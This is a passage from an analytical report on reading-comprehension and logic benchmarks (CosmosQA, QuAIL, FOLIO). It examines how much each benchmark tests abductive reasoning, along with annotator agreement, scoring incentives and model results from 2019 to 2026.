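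The questions whose correct answer is "None of the above" raise a related problem, because some of them may have a second defensible answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) includes a guideline that allows this option to replace the right answer in questions with definite answers, such as 2 + 2, where an approximate answer won't do. Most CosmosQA answers are only plausible, so after the best one is removed, another may still be acceptable. Huang and colleagues don't mention rechecking the altered questions.

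### How much of CosmosQA is abductive?

Huang and colleagues sorted 500 randomly chosen questions by the kind of reasoning they require, leaving out those whose answer is "None of the above". Only 6.2% required no common sense. This table adds a last column showing whether questions of each kind ask for an explanation.

| Kind of question | Share | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Causes or effects of an event | 27.2% | Explanation or prediction |
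| Facts about the situation | 23.8% | Usually a description |
| Motives | 16.0% | Explanation |
| Reactions to an event | 13.2% | Prediction |
| Other, such as cultural norms | 12.6% | Varies |
| What happened before or after | 12.4% | Sometimes explanation, often prediction |
| Counterfactuals | 4.4% | What would have happened otherwise |

The shares add up to 109.6%, so some questions must belong to more than one kind.

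In the strict sense, a question is abductive if it asks for a hypothesis that would explain something in the passage. Questions about motives, which make up 16% of the sample, qualify. Questions about causes and preconditions do too, but the paper counts them together with questions about effects, in a group that makes up 27.2%. If that whole group were about causes and none of it overlapped with the motive questions, the abductive share would be 16.0 + 27.2 = 43.2%. If half were about causes, the share would be about 30%. A few questions about earlier events might also qualify, where the earlier event explains the later one. A reasonable estimate is that about a third of CosmosQA is strictly abductive, and the share is unlikely to be much more than half.

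Some researchers use the term "abductive reasoning" more broadly. In their survey *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, Bhargava and Ng (2022) define it as finding the most likely explanation for incomplete observations. They name two representative benchmarks, CosmosQA and HellaSwag, the latter of which has a model choose the best ending for a text. But their sample CosmosQA question asks for a prediction of what the narrator might do after the situation described.

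There is a case for this usage, because predicting what happens next often requires explaining what has already happened. *Commonsense Evidence Generation and Injection in Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reprints a question about an old man who is lying on the pavement, dazed and bleeding, while a young man nearby dials his phone. The reader must choose what may happen after the call, and the right answer is that an ambulance will come. A reader would normally infer that the young man is calling for help, since that would best explain why he is dialing, and then predict what usually follows such a call.

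Counterfactual questions can work the same way. A blogger with a headache had so much fun chatting with friends that she forgot to sleep and went to bed at about seven in the morning. The question asks what might have happened if she hadn't chatted with them, and the answer is that she wouldn't have woken up with a headache. To answer it, the reader must first infer that the chat kept her from sleeping and that the lack of sleep caused the headache.

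However, a model can answer these questions correctly without inferring the explanation. In the phone call question, the other options are that a taxi picks up the young man and that a bus arrives. Ambulances are more closely associated with blood than taxis or buses are, so a model could choose correctly without considering why anyone was calling. The explanation also isn't among the options, so the score doesn't measure whether the model found it. Many CosmosQA questions may well involve abduction, as the wider usage implies, but the overall score doesn't measure it. A separate score for questions about causes and motives would come closer to doing so, but Huang and colleagues report only overall accuracy for their models.

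### The results in 2019

Huang and colleagues tested several systems on the 7,000 test questions:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching words with the passage | 24.9% |
| Four reading systems without pretraining | 44.4–48.2% |
| GPT | 54.4% |
| BERT | 67.1% |
| BERT with another published add-on | 67.6% |
| BERT with Huang and colleagues' add-on | 68.4% |
| People | 94.0% |

Matching words did no better than guessing, so the advice to the question writers seems to have worked. The large gains came from pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of ordinary text before being trained on the questions. The team's own addition to BERT, which compares the passage, the question and each answer with one another before scoring the answer, gained only 1.3 points. BERT without the addition scored slightly higher still, at 68.9%, when the team first trained it on SWAG, another commonsense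 dataset.

BERT's 68.4% on CosmosQA is close to the best score on ART at the time, 68.9%. Correcting for guessing, however, lowers the scores to about 58% on CosmosQA and about 38% on ART. Part of the difference comes from ART's adversarial filter.

The human score comes from a majority vote of three workers on 200 questions. With so few questions, the Wilson interval runs from about 90% to 97%. The checking stage also favored human performance, because it removed questions on which most workers disagreed with the author.

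On the cupboard question, one of the older reading systems answered that the blogger had split up with Dustin and needed to get rid of his things. Huang and colleagues think it chose this answer because it shares the most words with the passage. BERT answered that the blogger was tired of having food in the house. Only the version of BERT with the team's addition answered that the blogger needed room.

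Hiding the question lowered BERT's accuracy on CosmosQA by less than three points, from 67.1% to 64.5%, and BERT beat guessing even when it saw only the answer choices. Huang and colleagues explain that there are only a few broad types of question, so a model can often guess the type from the passage and the answers. This makes it harder to treat a right answer as evidence of abduction, since BERT often answered correctly without being told whether to look for a cause or an effect.

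Huang and colleagues also examined 100 of their best system's mistakes:

- In 33, it chose something that conflicts with common sense. Asked what a mother would do if she couldn't find a daycare center, it answered that she would leave the baby at home alone, instead of looking for a babysitter.
- In 30, it failed to combine information from several sentences.
- In 19, it failed to make several inferences in a row, as in the question about the headache.
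- In 14, the right answer was "None of the above".

Only 8.7% of the development questions have the answer "None of the above", and the system got 31.7% of all development questions wrong. Together with the fourteen mistakes, these figures imply that it failed on about half of the "None of the above" questions and about 30% of the rest. Fourteen mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, but judging that every explanation is poor seems to have been harder than picking a good one. Huang and colleagues point out that nothing in the passage directly supports the words "None of the above", so the model has to reach that answer by comparing the others.

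### How far the gap has closed

Scores rose quickly at first. By 2020, RoBERTa, a model with the same design as BERT but better training, reached 79.2% on the test set. Liu, Yang and colleagues raised this to 83.6% with a system that generates extra evidence before answering. For the man on the pavement, it wrote that the caller would ask for medical attention and retrieved the facts that blood and ambulances are found at hospitals. The evidence accounts for only part of the improvement. On the development set, the same system scored 82.1% without it and 83.2% with it.

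The highest score since then is 91.8%, from March 2021, according to Wizwand's *Commonsense Question Answering on CosmosQA*, a web page that collects published results. If that figure is right, the gap between models and people shrank from 25.6 points to 2.2 in under two years. Wizwand doesn't name the models behind its scores, so the figure deserves some caution.

More recent scores on the four-choice questions are mostly lower. The best 2026 result on Wizwand's page is 82.4%. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured 81.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, and 42.6% for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model from the same year. They scored each model by the probabilities it assigned to the candidate answers.

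This doesn't mean that language models have got worse, because BERT and RoBERTa had trained on CosmosQA's roughly 25,000 training questions. They could therefore learn the crowdworkers' habits and how often "None of the above" is right. Liu, Joshi and colleagues used general pretrained models without that training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, still beat the best system of 2019 by almost 13 points.

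In the same experiment, Liu, Joshi and colleagues found internal features that are more active when a model reads story-like text, and switched them off. This lowered accuracy on CosmosQA by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Gemma, compared with switching off the same number of random features. It caused no such loss on a set of elementary science questions. The models therefore seem to make some use of what they have learned about stories when they answer CosmosQA questions, although the effect is small.

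In *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 correctly answered all 30 CosmosQA questions it was given. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 goes down to 89%, so the sample is too small to show whether the model was better than the best system of 2021 or better than people. Some later papers turn the questions into true/false claims, and their results aren't comparable with any of these scores because guessing gets 50%.

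The strongest models of 2026 would probably score at least as well as the 2021 system, since the best small models have improved so much without special training. But the difference between 91.8% and 94.0% is already smaller than the uncertainty in the human score. A model that scored 97% might be better than people at explaining everyday events, or it might only be better at predicting which answer a crowdworker intended.

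## QuAIL: deciding whether the text supports a guess

Some questions about a text can't be answered from the text or from common sense. If a blogger mentions a brother without naming him, any name would be a blind guess. *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020) introduced QuAIL (Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence), a dataset that mixes such questions with questions that the text answers and questions where everyday knowledge makes one answer more likely than the rest. The model has to distinguish between the three kinds.

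In a 2020 blog post, *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)*, the same team explains the three levels using the example of someone shopping for a laptop. The shopper can look up how much memory the laptop has. No description mentions whether its camera will show the shopper's nostrils on video calls, but the shopper can work that out from a photo and some knowledge of optics. The shopper can't know how the keyboard feels until they type on it.

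Every question in QuAIL has three written answers and a fourth option, "not enough information". That option means that the text gives no reason to prefer any of the answers, whereas "None of the above" in CosmosQA means that the right answer isn't listed. If a question asks for a brother's name and offers Tom, Mark and Steve, one of them may well be right even though the text doesn't favor it. A reader who picks "not enough information" can suspend judgment, unlike van Fraassen's princess, who had to open one of the doors.

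### Nine kinds of question

QuAIL labels each question as one of nine kinds, with roughly equal numbers of each. The examples below come from Rogers and colleagues. The last column is this report's addition and uses the same strict sense of abduction as the estimate for CosmosQA.

| Kind | Example | Source of the answer | Abductive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | What did John do? | Text | No |
| Order of events | Did X happen before, after or during Y? | Text | No |
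| Character identity | Who ate the cake? | Text | No |
| Causality | Why did John eat the cake? | Text or world knowledge | Yes |
| Properties | What kind of food does John probably like? | World knowledge | Sometimes |
| Beliefs | What does John think about Mary? | World knowledge | Sometimes |
| Subsequent state | What does John do next? | World knowledge | Usually prediction |
| Duration | How long did it probably take John to eat the cake? | World knowledge | No |
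| Unanswerable | What is John's brother's name? | Neither | No |

Questions about properties and beliefs are abductive when the answer would explain somebody's behavior. If John takes a third slice of cake, the best explanation may be that he likes cake. If he crosses the street whenever he sees Mary, the best explanation may be that he dislikes her. But a text can also state John's tastes outright, and then the reader doesn't have to infer them.

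Each kind makes up about a ninth of the dataset. If only causality questions count as abductive, they give an abductive share of about 11%. Including every question about properties and beliefs would raise it to 33%. Salimi and colleagues define text datasets for commonsense abduction as those that present everyday situations and ask for an explanation of an event, state or transition. Most of QuAIL doesn't meet that definition, but its labels allow a separate score for causality, which CosmosQA's published results lack.

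The labels are approximate. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "quail"* includes a question about what the narrator thinks of a cousin after the events in the text. The question is about a belief, but its label is "subsequent state".

Two papers that turn QuAIL's questions into true/false claims treat abduction more broadly. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) says the dataset naturally involves abductive inference. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) supports this view by saying that people who solve the questions by hand often start by inferring what context the text came from. That inference is abductive even when the question is about something else.

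### The hunters and the bite

Rogers and colleagues illustrate all nine kinds with the opening of a short story, *The Bear* by Michael E. Shea. Three hunters fight a beast in a dark forest. An arrow tears through flesh, something roars, then there is silence. Char, the oldest, stands over a heap of black fur with a sword in one hand and a bow in the other. He asks whether the beast got either of the others. Ranur shows him a hand wound so deep that Char thinks he can see bone. Char urgently asks whether the beast clawed or bit him. Ranur says it bit him, and Char shoots him through the heart.

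One question asks why there was blood. The options are that Char shot something, that Lorfel (the third hunter) had an axe, that Char had a sword, and that there isn't enough information. The intended answer is presumably the first. The text doesn't say who fired the arrow at the beast, but Char is holding a bow, so the reader can infer that it was Char. Having an axe or a sword doesn't by itself explain the blood. But the story's first sentence mentions steel and blood together before any arrow appears, so the sword may have drawn blood first. As with many questions in CosmosQA, the answer is right because it is the best one offered.

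Another question asks what is probably true about the beast's bite, and the sensible answer is that it is extremely dangerous. A reader can reach this conclusion by abduction from Char's behavior. Char chose Ranur for his skill, cares whether the wound came from teeth or claws, and kills Ranur as soon as he hears the answer. This behavior would make sense if the bite passed something on, as a werewolf's does. A reader who recognizes this kind of story will quickly think of that explanation.

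But a reader can answer correctly without thinking of that explanation. The other two written answers are that the bite is harmless and that it helps people, and both are obviously wrong for a bite that goes down to the bone. A question asking why Char shot Ranur would test the explanation much more directly, but it isn't among the paper's nine examples.

The unanswerable question is what was done with Ranur's body. The hunters might have burned it to avoid spreading disease, buried it, or left it with the beast's corpse. The excerpt ends as Ranur falls, so the correct answer in the key is "not enough information". But a reader who has worked out why Char killed Ranur has some reason to favor burning.

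Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the bite is contagious. If it is, the chances of burning, burial and abandonment are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If it isn't, they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Then:

- Burned: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48
- Buried: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29
- Abandoned: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23

Rogers and colleagues define an unanswerable question as one whose options are equally likely, and by that definition this question is answerable. But they also describe the task as deciding whether the reader can make a confident guess, and a guess at 0.48 is hardly confident. The two standards will conflict like this more often for readers who are better at abduction, because a good explanation of the story makes some possible sequels more likely than others.

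### The texts and their questions

QuAIL contains 800 texts, 200 each from fiction, political news, blogs and personal stories on the question-and-answer site Quora. Each text is 300 to 350 words long, more than four times the length of the average CosmosQA passage. Rogers and colleagues picked the texts by hand from the beginnings of works or chapters, so that they would make sense on their own. They chose fiction by little-known writers, and personal stories, partly because the same characters and events were unlikely to have appeared in a language model's pretraining data. That protection has probably weakened, because the dataset has been online since 2020.

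For each text, two crowdworkers wrote nine questions each, one of every kind, for a total of 18 per text and 14,400 overall. The paper rounds this up to 15,000. For each unanswerable question, the instructions on the form were to write three plausible but incorrect answers.

The crowdworkers tended to write simple factual questions whatever the form asked for, so the team tried two ways of getting the question types it wanted. For the fiction, computer science students edited the questions by hand. For the other three sources, the form checked each entry against a list of keywords. A question about the order of events, for instance, had to contain a word such as "before" or "after".

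Rogers and colleagues then examined 180 questions from each procedure. They found problems with the answers in 11.1% of the student-edited questions and 16.7% of the keyword-checked ones. The difference could be due to chance, and the team judged the two procedures comparable. Most of the faulty questions had more than one correct answer, and a few had none.

These faults limit how high a score can go. Overall, about 15% of the questions are faulty, weighting the two rates by the number of texts. If each faulty question had two correct answers and the key accepted only one, a perfect reader would miss half of them and score about 92%.

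The students also introduced a bias of their own. A quarter of the questions that they had labeled as being about properties were really about causes, a mistake that none of the crowdworkers made. (The paper and the blog post disagree about which procedure produced more mislabeled questions overall. The paper gives 11.7% for the students and 6.7% for the keyword check, and the blog post has these the other way round.)

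### Two volunteers and the answer key

To see whether people agree with the key, Rogers and colleagues gave 180 questions to two volunteers, both native English speakers. They measured agreement among three sets of answers, the key's and each volunteer's, with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here the share of pairs of answers that differ. Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

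With four options in shuffled positions, two random answers differ about 75% of the time. An alpha of 0.60 therefore means an observed disagreement (Dₒ) of 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, so two answers to the same question match about 70% of the time. They match about 44% of the time at an alpha of 0.25 and about 87% of the time at 0.83.

The volunteers answered the questions in two arrangements. One combined all nine kinds of question. The other separated the world-knowledge questions from the rest, so the unanswerable questions appeared only with questions that the text answers.

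| Kind | All kinds together | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Order of events | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Character identity | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Unanswerable | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Causality | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Properties | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Beliefs | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Subsequent state | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Duration | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Overall | 0.60 | 0.78 (first four kinds), 0.70 (last five) |

The unanswerable questions changed most, from 0.83 to 0.25, although their wording was the same in both arrangements. When they appear only with text-based questions, a reader can simply choose "not enough information" whenever the answer isn't in the text. That rule fails when world-knowledge questions are included, because the text doesn't state their answers either. The reader must then decide how much more likely one answer must be than the others to justify choosing it.

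Rogers and colleagues first suggested that the volunteers were unwilling to guess and treated world-knowledge questions as unanswerable. This could explain why agreement on beliefs fell from 0.85 to 0.62, but not why it fell on unanswerable questions, where refusing to guess would have matched the answer key. For those questions, Rogers and colleagues offer the opposite explanation in the blog post, that people dislike admitting they don't know and so pick an answer. They also suggest that borderline judgments are tiring. Volunteers probably made both kinds of mistake, since a reader who is unsure whether the text supports a guess can err either way.

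For questions about duration, however, agreement was low in both arrangements, so the mixing was not the main cause. People may disagree about how long things take, or they may be less willing to guess.

The sample included only 20 questions of each kind, so small differences in the table mean little. But the main pattern recurred when the team repeated the test with 180 questions from a reworded set. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.61 overall but no better than chance on unanswerable and duration questions.

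Agreement was highest for causality questions in both arrangements, which is encouraging for abduction. People seem to agree fairly well about why something in a story happened, but much less about whether they know enough to answer. The "correct" answer to an unanswerable question therefore partly reflects one crowdworker's judgment of how much evidence is enough, and a model that judges this differently may be reasoning just as well.

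### When a guess is worth making

Where to draw the line depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right guess earns one point, a wrong guess loses c points, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the likeliest answer has probability p, guessing pays on average when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, the reader should always guess. If the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, the reader should guess when p is above 0.5, and if it is four times the reward, when p is above 0.8. With the numbers above, "burned" is worth guessing at a penalty of 0.9 but not at a penalty of 1.

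QuAIL gives a point for matching the answer key, including when the correct answer is "not enough information", and deducts nothing for a wrong answer. To score well, a model has to predict whether a question was written to be unanswerable, which can be easier than judging the evidence. Rogers and colleagues point out that crowdworkers mostly wrote unanswerable questions about facts and characters, because these were the easiest to think of. A model trained on QuAIL could therefore learn that questions about duration nearly always have an answer.

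People don't seem to have a fixed standard for "sufficiently good", since the volunteers' standard shifted with the other questions on the page. A fairer test could state in the instructions how heavily mistakes are penalized, or ask for probabilities and score those.

### The results in 2020

Rogers and colleagues tested several systems on 15% of the questions. The simplest one in the table below usually picks the longest answer. The next, based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), looks for words from the question and the answer that occur close together in the text. For a word or phrase x from the question and y from the answer, it computes

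PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))],

where P(x, y) is the probability of finding both within ten words of each other. It then picks the answer with the highest average. TriAN is a neural network that draws on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Guessing gets 25%.

| Kind | Longest answer | PMI | TriAN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 35.9% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Order of events | 36.3% | 42.5% | 55.5% | 52.9% |
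| Character identity | 32.3% | 48.3% | 53.1% | 46.2% |
| Causality | 46.8% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 67.1% |
| Properties | 35.0% | 33.7% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Beliefs | 30.9% | 37.5% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| Subsequent state | 29.5% | 32.9% | 47.5% | 56.7% |
| Duration | 33.6% | 37.0% | 56.9% | 63.8% |
| Unanswerable | 12.2% | 23.3% | 65.0% | 54.2% |
| All | 35.6% | 41.8% | 54.7% | 55.9% |

BERT did best on causality questions, the most abductive kind, but so did the two systems that do no reasoning. The one that counts nearby words scored 57.8%, and the one that picks the longest answer scored 46.8%. In the blog post, Rogers and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers wrote longer answers for the true cause than for the false ones. BERT's 67.1% on causality is therefore weak evidence that it could find explanations.

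A linguist then reworded 556 questions about 30 of the fiction texts to remove overlapping words that gave away the right answer and to make the wrong answers more tempting. BERT's accuracy on these texts fell by 17 points, to 36%. It fell by 27 points, to 30%, on causality questions and by 39 points, to 31%, on belief questions. Human agreement stayed about the same, so the rewording had removed clues that only BERT needed.

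The scores on unanswerable questions are even harder to interpret. The highest, 65.9%, came from a system that averages numerical representations of all the words in the text and question, then picks the answer closest to that average. Across all question types, this system did worse than guessing. Rogers and colleagues think the average of a long text is vague enough to resemble the phrase "not enough information", which is also vague.

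BERT's score on these questions was unstable. It was 54.2% in the paper, but the blog post gives 69.1% in one table of updated results and 30.8% in another. Text Machine Lab's *QuAIL*, the official results page, also lists 30.8%. After training BERT with eight random starting points and on eight splits of the data, Rogers and colleagues listed unanswerable questions among the least stable types, along with causality and duration. They warned against drawing conclusions from single runs.

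### Later results

Better pretraining raised the overall score within about a year. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on QuAIL and measured 73.3%, up from BERT's original 55.9%. After correcting for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing about 64% and 41% of the answers.

Vania and colleagues also estimated how hard each question in 29 datasets was, based on which of 18 models answered it correctly. QuAIL was among the five datasets with the hardest questions. But their QuAIL test set has 556 questions, the same number as the reworded set, so the ranking probably applies to the reworded questions rather than typical ones.

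Few researchers have reported scores on the original four-option format since then. The official results page, last updated in June 2021, lists only the team's BERT and PMI systems. *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron* (2025), a paper on combining several trained models into one, reports QuAIL scores between 23% and 30% for versions of T5, an older Google model. These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, but none of the versions had trained on QuAIL, so the results mainly show how much training on QuAIL's questions helped the systems of 2020 and 2021.

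Current models would very likely do far better on the questions that have answers, but it is less clear whether they would decline to answer the others. In *MRCEval* (2025), Ma, Peng and colleagues tested 28 models on 200 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying text and 200 questions from CosmosQA, choosing ones that at least one of three small models had got wrong. Gemini-2.0-flash scored 85.0% on the unanswerable questions and 50.5% on CosmosQA, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 63.5% and 73.5%. Gemini may have needed more evidence before it would choose an answer, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

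*Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Jev, the commercial system that also took the ART test, on medical questions whose options included "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer." GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly and chose "None of the above" for 73.9% of the questions where that was right. But it chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162 unanswerable questions, and for 4.3% when it answered without reasoning first. Jev chose it for 10.5%. A hundred of the unanswerable questions were about an organ that doesn't exist, and Jev gave a definite medical answer to 52 of them.

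Neither system had any warning that some questions might be unanswerable. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions. With prompts that mentioned the possibility, it did so for 44% to 52%. QuAIL's volunteers also answered the same questions differently depending on what they had reason to expect. A current model's score on QuAIL's unanswerable questions would probably depend just as heavily on the wording of the prompt as GPT-4o's answers did.

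## FOLIO: turning a test of proof into a test of missing knowledge

People have to judge whether a QuAIL text supports an answer, and they often disagree. In FOLIO, a computer program can determine the answer. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,430 conclusions, each with a short set of premises. The task is to decide whether the premises entail the conclusion ("true"), entail its negation ("false") or entail neither ("unknown").

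As published, FOLIO tests deduction. It becomes a test of abduction only when researchers alter a problem so that the proof no longer works and the model has to supply the missing knowledge.

### Turkeys and moths

One set of premises lists six types of wild turkey: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated. Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types, so it is true that he is Ocellated and false that he is Eastern. No premise mentions Joey, so whether Joey is a wild turkey is unknown.

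Each premise also comes as a formula in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things and their properties. The formula for the list of types is

∀x (WildTurkey(x) → Eastern(x) ∨ Osceola(x) ∨ Goulds(x) ∨ Merriams(x) ∨ RioGrande(x) ∨ Ocellated(x)),

which means that for anything x, if x is a wild turkey, then x belongs to at least one of the six types. Putting Tom in place of x and crossing out five types leaves Ocellated(Tom).

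Computer science students and researchers with training in logic wrote the sentences and the formulas. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then checked the labels.

Everyday knowledge can lead to wrong answers in this test. In another problem, the premises are that butterflies have thin antennae, moths are not butterflies, and *Cerura vinula* is a moth. GPT-4 judged the statement that *Cerura vinula* does not have thin antennae to be true. The right answer is "unknown", because a rule about butterflies implies nothing about moths. Many moths have feathery antennae, so a person who knows about moths might make the same mistake. Schoelkopf and colleagues attributed about 5% of GPT-4's wrong answers to commonsense shortcuts.

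With eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 64.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Writing out a chain of thought raised its score to 68.9%. The best score in the paper, 78.1%, came from a system in which GPT-4 translates the problem into formulas and a solver does the proof. Students who knew first-order logic got 96.0% right, but high school and community college students got only 61.8%, so FOLIO requires training in logic that ART does not. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would very likely score much higher.

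### Premises that people leave out

People rarely write down everything a proof needs. From "the library is in Leeds" and "Leeds is in Yorkshire", a reader would conclude that the library is in Yorkshire. A prover needs a further rule to reach that conclusion: if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. Schoelkopf and colleagues found that their writers had left out such rules, and added them as premises.

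They may not have found them all. In one problem, employees who are good at time management are efficient, efficient employees perform better than others, and those who perform better have more opportunities for promotion. James does not have more opportunities. According to the answer key, it is false that James exercises every week and is good at time management. The proof works backwards from his lack of opportunities. He does not perform better than others, so he is not efficient, so he is not good at time management.

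But the printed premises don't state that James is an employee. If he weren't, none of these rules would apply to him. The formulas may treat everyone in the problem as an employee, but someone who has only the English sentences must assume that James is one.

### Breaking the proof

*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, which introduced the ARGOS system for solving such problems, deliberately reintroduces gaps into FOLIO. Deleting premises at random would not work, because many of them are not common knowledge. If the turkey problem lost the premise that Tom is not an Osceola wild turkey, a model could not recover it from everyday knowledge.

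Instead, annotators replaced a phrase with a rough synonym, such as "NBA player" with "pro basketball player". This works only if the old phrase remains elsewhere in the problem, because if every "NBA player" became a "pro basketball player", the proof would still work. The researchers discarded problems that had no suitable replacement or whose proof still worked after the change. That left 108 problems, all with the answer "true" or "false". With so few problems, a score of 80% has a Wilson interval of about 71% to 86%.

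A problem about an animal called Fido, which the paper reprints, shows what such a gap looks like. Slightly reworded, its premises are:

1. Every Bengal tiger is a tiger.
2. Every tiger is a cat.
3. No cat is a dog.
4. Every husky is a dog.
5. Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat.

The question is whether Fido is a "husky animal". By premises 1, 2 and 5, Fido is a cat in either case. By premise 3 he is not a dog, and by premise 4 he is not a husky. There the proof stops. If a prover treats "husky" and "husky animal" as two unrelated symbols, it can only answer "unknown". The missing premise is

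∀x (HuskyAnimal(x) → Husky(x)),

or "every husky animal is a husky". Since Fido is not a husky, it follows that he is not a husky animal, and the answer is "false". The converse rule, that every husky is a husky animal, is just as true but would not help, because something that isn't a husky could still be a husky animal of another kind.

In other problems, the missing rule can be false because it runs in the wrong direction. Suppose a problem contains the rule "all NBA players travel a lot" and the fact "Marcus is an NBA player". If an annotator changes the fact to "Marcus is a pro basketball player", the proof that he travels a lot needs the rule that every pro basketball player is an NBA player, which is false because there are other leagues. If the annotator instead changes the rule to "all pro basketball players travel a lot", the proof needs the rule that every NBA player is a pro basketball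 player, which is true.

*Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* also uses an altered FOLIO, on which GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, scores 82% by majority vote, with guessing at 50%. In its example, "teacher" replaces "professor" in parts of a problem, and the missing rule runs both ways:

∀x (Professor(x) ↔ Teacher(x)).

The half of this rule that makes every teacher a professor is false, since primary school teachers are not professors. A reader would accept it only within this problem, by guessing that the writer used "teacher" and "professor" for the same job.

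### The missing-premise problem

*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* gives a general definition of these problems. Let P be the premises and Q the statement in question, and let ⊢ mean "entails". The problem has a missing premise when P entails neither Q nor its negation:

P ⊬ Q and P ⊬ ¬Q.

The task is to find a set C of commonsense statements, consistent with P, that settles the question:

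P ∧ C ⊢ Q or P ∧ C ⊢ ¬Q.

In the Fido problem, Q is "Fido is a husky animal", C contains the rule about husky animals, and P and C together entail ¬Q.

C must be commonsense, because otherwise anyone could settle the question either way by adding Q or ¬Q itself. Logic provides no test for commonsense, so in practice the researchers count a statement as commonsense if a language model rates it as true when given no context.

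Two people might complete the same proof with different statements, so one might worry that they could reach opposite answers. The paper proves that they can't, provided that all of commonsense taken together is consistent with P. If K is the set of all commonsense statements, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that two parts of K give opposite answers, so that P ∧ C₁ ⊢ Q and P ∧ C₂ ⊢ ¬Q.
2. In deduction, adding premises never cancels a conclusion. P ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ therefore entails both Q and ¬Q, which is a contradiction.
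3. Since K includes everything in C₁ and C₂, P ∧ K entails the same contradiction.
4. But P and K are consistent by assumption, so no such C₁ and C₂ exist.

The assumption is stronger than it may look. C₁ and C₂ could each be consistent with P and still contradict each other.

### When commonsense contradicts itself

Suppose P describes Pip, a sparrow with a broken wing, and the question is whether Pip can fly. One reader adds the rule that sparrows can fly and answers "true". Another adds the rule that birds with broken wings can't fly and answers "false". Each rule is consistent with P, but the two together are not, so the proof of uniqueness doesn't apply.

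Most people would still agree that Pip can't fly, because they treat "sparrows can fly" as a rule with exceptions. Logicians can remove the contradiction by writing the exceptions into the rule, so that a bird can fly unless it is abnormal in some way. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, tested their system on a well-known set of such rules, under which a wounded bird counts as abnormal. With rules like these, though, proving that a healthy sparrow can fly requires assuming that nothing is wrong with it. New information can overturn that assumption, so the conclusion is defeasible again.

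In other problems, the premises conflict with commonsense. Fido is a typical name for a dog, and a language model given only the name will classify him as one. But the premises entail that Fido is a cat and that no cat is a dog, so adding "Fido is a dog" produces a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the enlarged premises would prove both that Fido is a husky animal and that he isn't. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* lists this problem and one about a horse called Detroit City among those that confused its system.

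People can also disagree about what commonsense is. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* uses the example of a guest who has no instructions about gifts and wonders whether to take one to a birthday party. One guest may believe that a birthday always calls for a gift, and another that hosts who want gifts ask for them. Both beliefs are defensible, and guests who reason correctly from them can reach opposite answers. The paper therefore does not assume a single shared commonsense. It counts a statement as true if more people would conclude that it is true than that it is false, so the right answer depends on which people are asked.

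### Is this abduction?

In the classical account, abduction begins with something that the reasoner knows to be true, such as the mess that Jenny finds at home. If T is her background knowledge and O is the mess, then in the logical version of abduction she looks for a hypothesis H such that

T ∧ H ⊢ O.

The mess is then her evidence for H.

A missing-premise problem has nearly the same form, with P in place of T, C in place of H and Q in place of O. But nobody has observed Q, and the reader has to work out whether it is true. Q therefore can't be evidence for C. Instead, C is a reason to believe Q. The reader already believes that husky animals are huskies and uses this to reach a conclusion about Fido. Once the reader has thought of the right rule, the rest is deduction. "Enthymeme", the philosophical term for an argument with an unstated premise, is a more exact name for such a problem.

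Salimi and colleagues accommodate both views in their survey. They define abduction as a process that begins with an observation, but they also include a kind of task they call "knowledge completion", in which a model supplies a missing fact or rule that makes a conclusion derivable.

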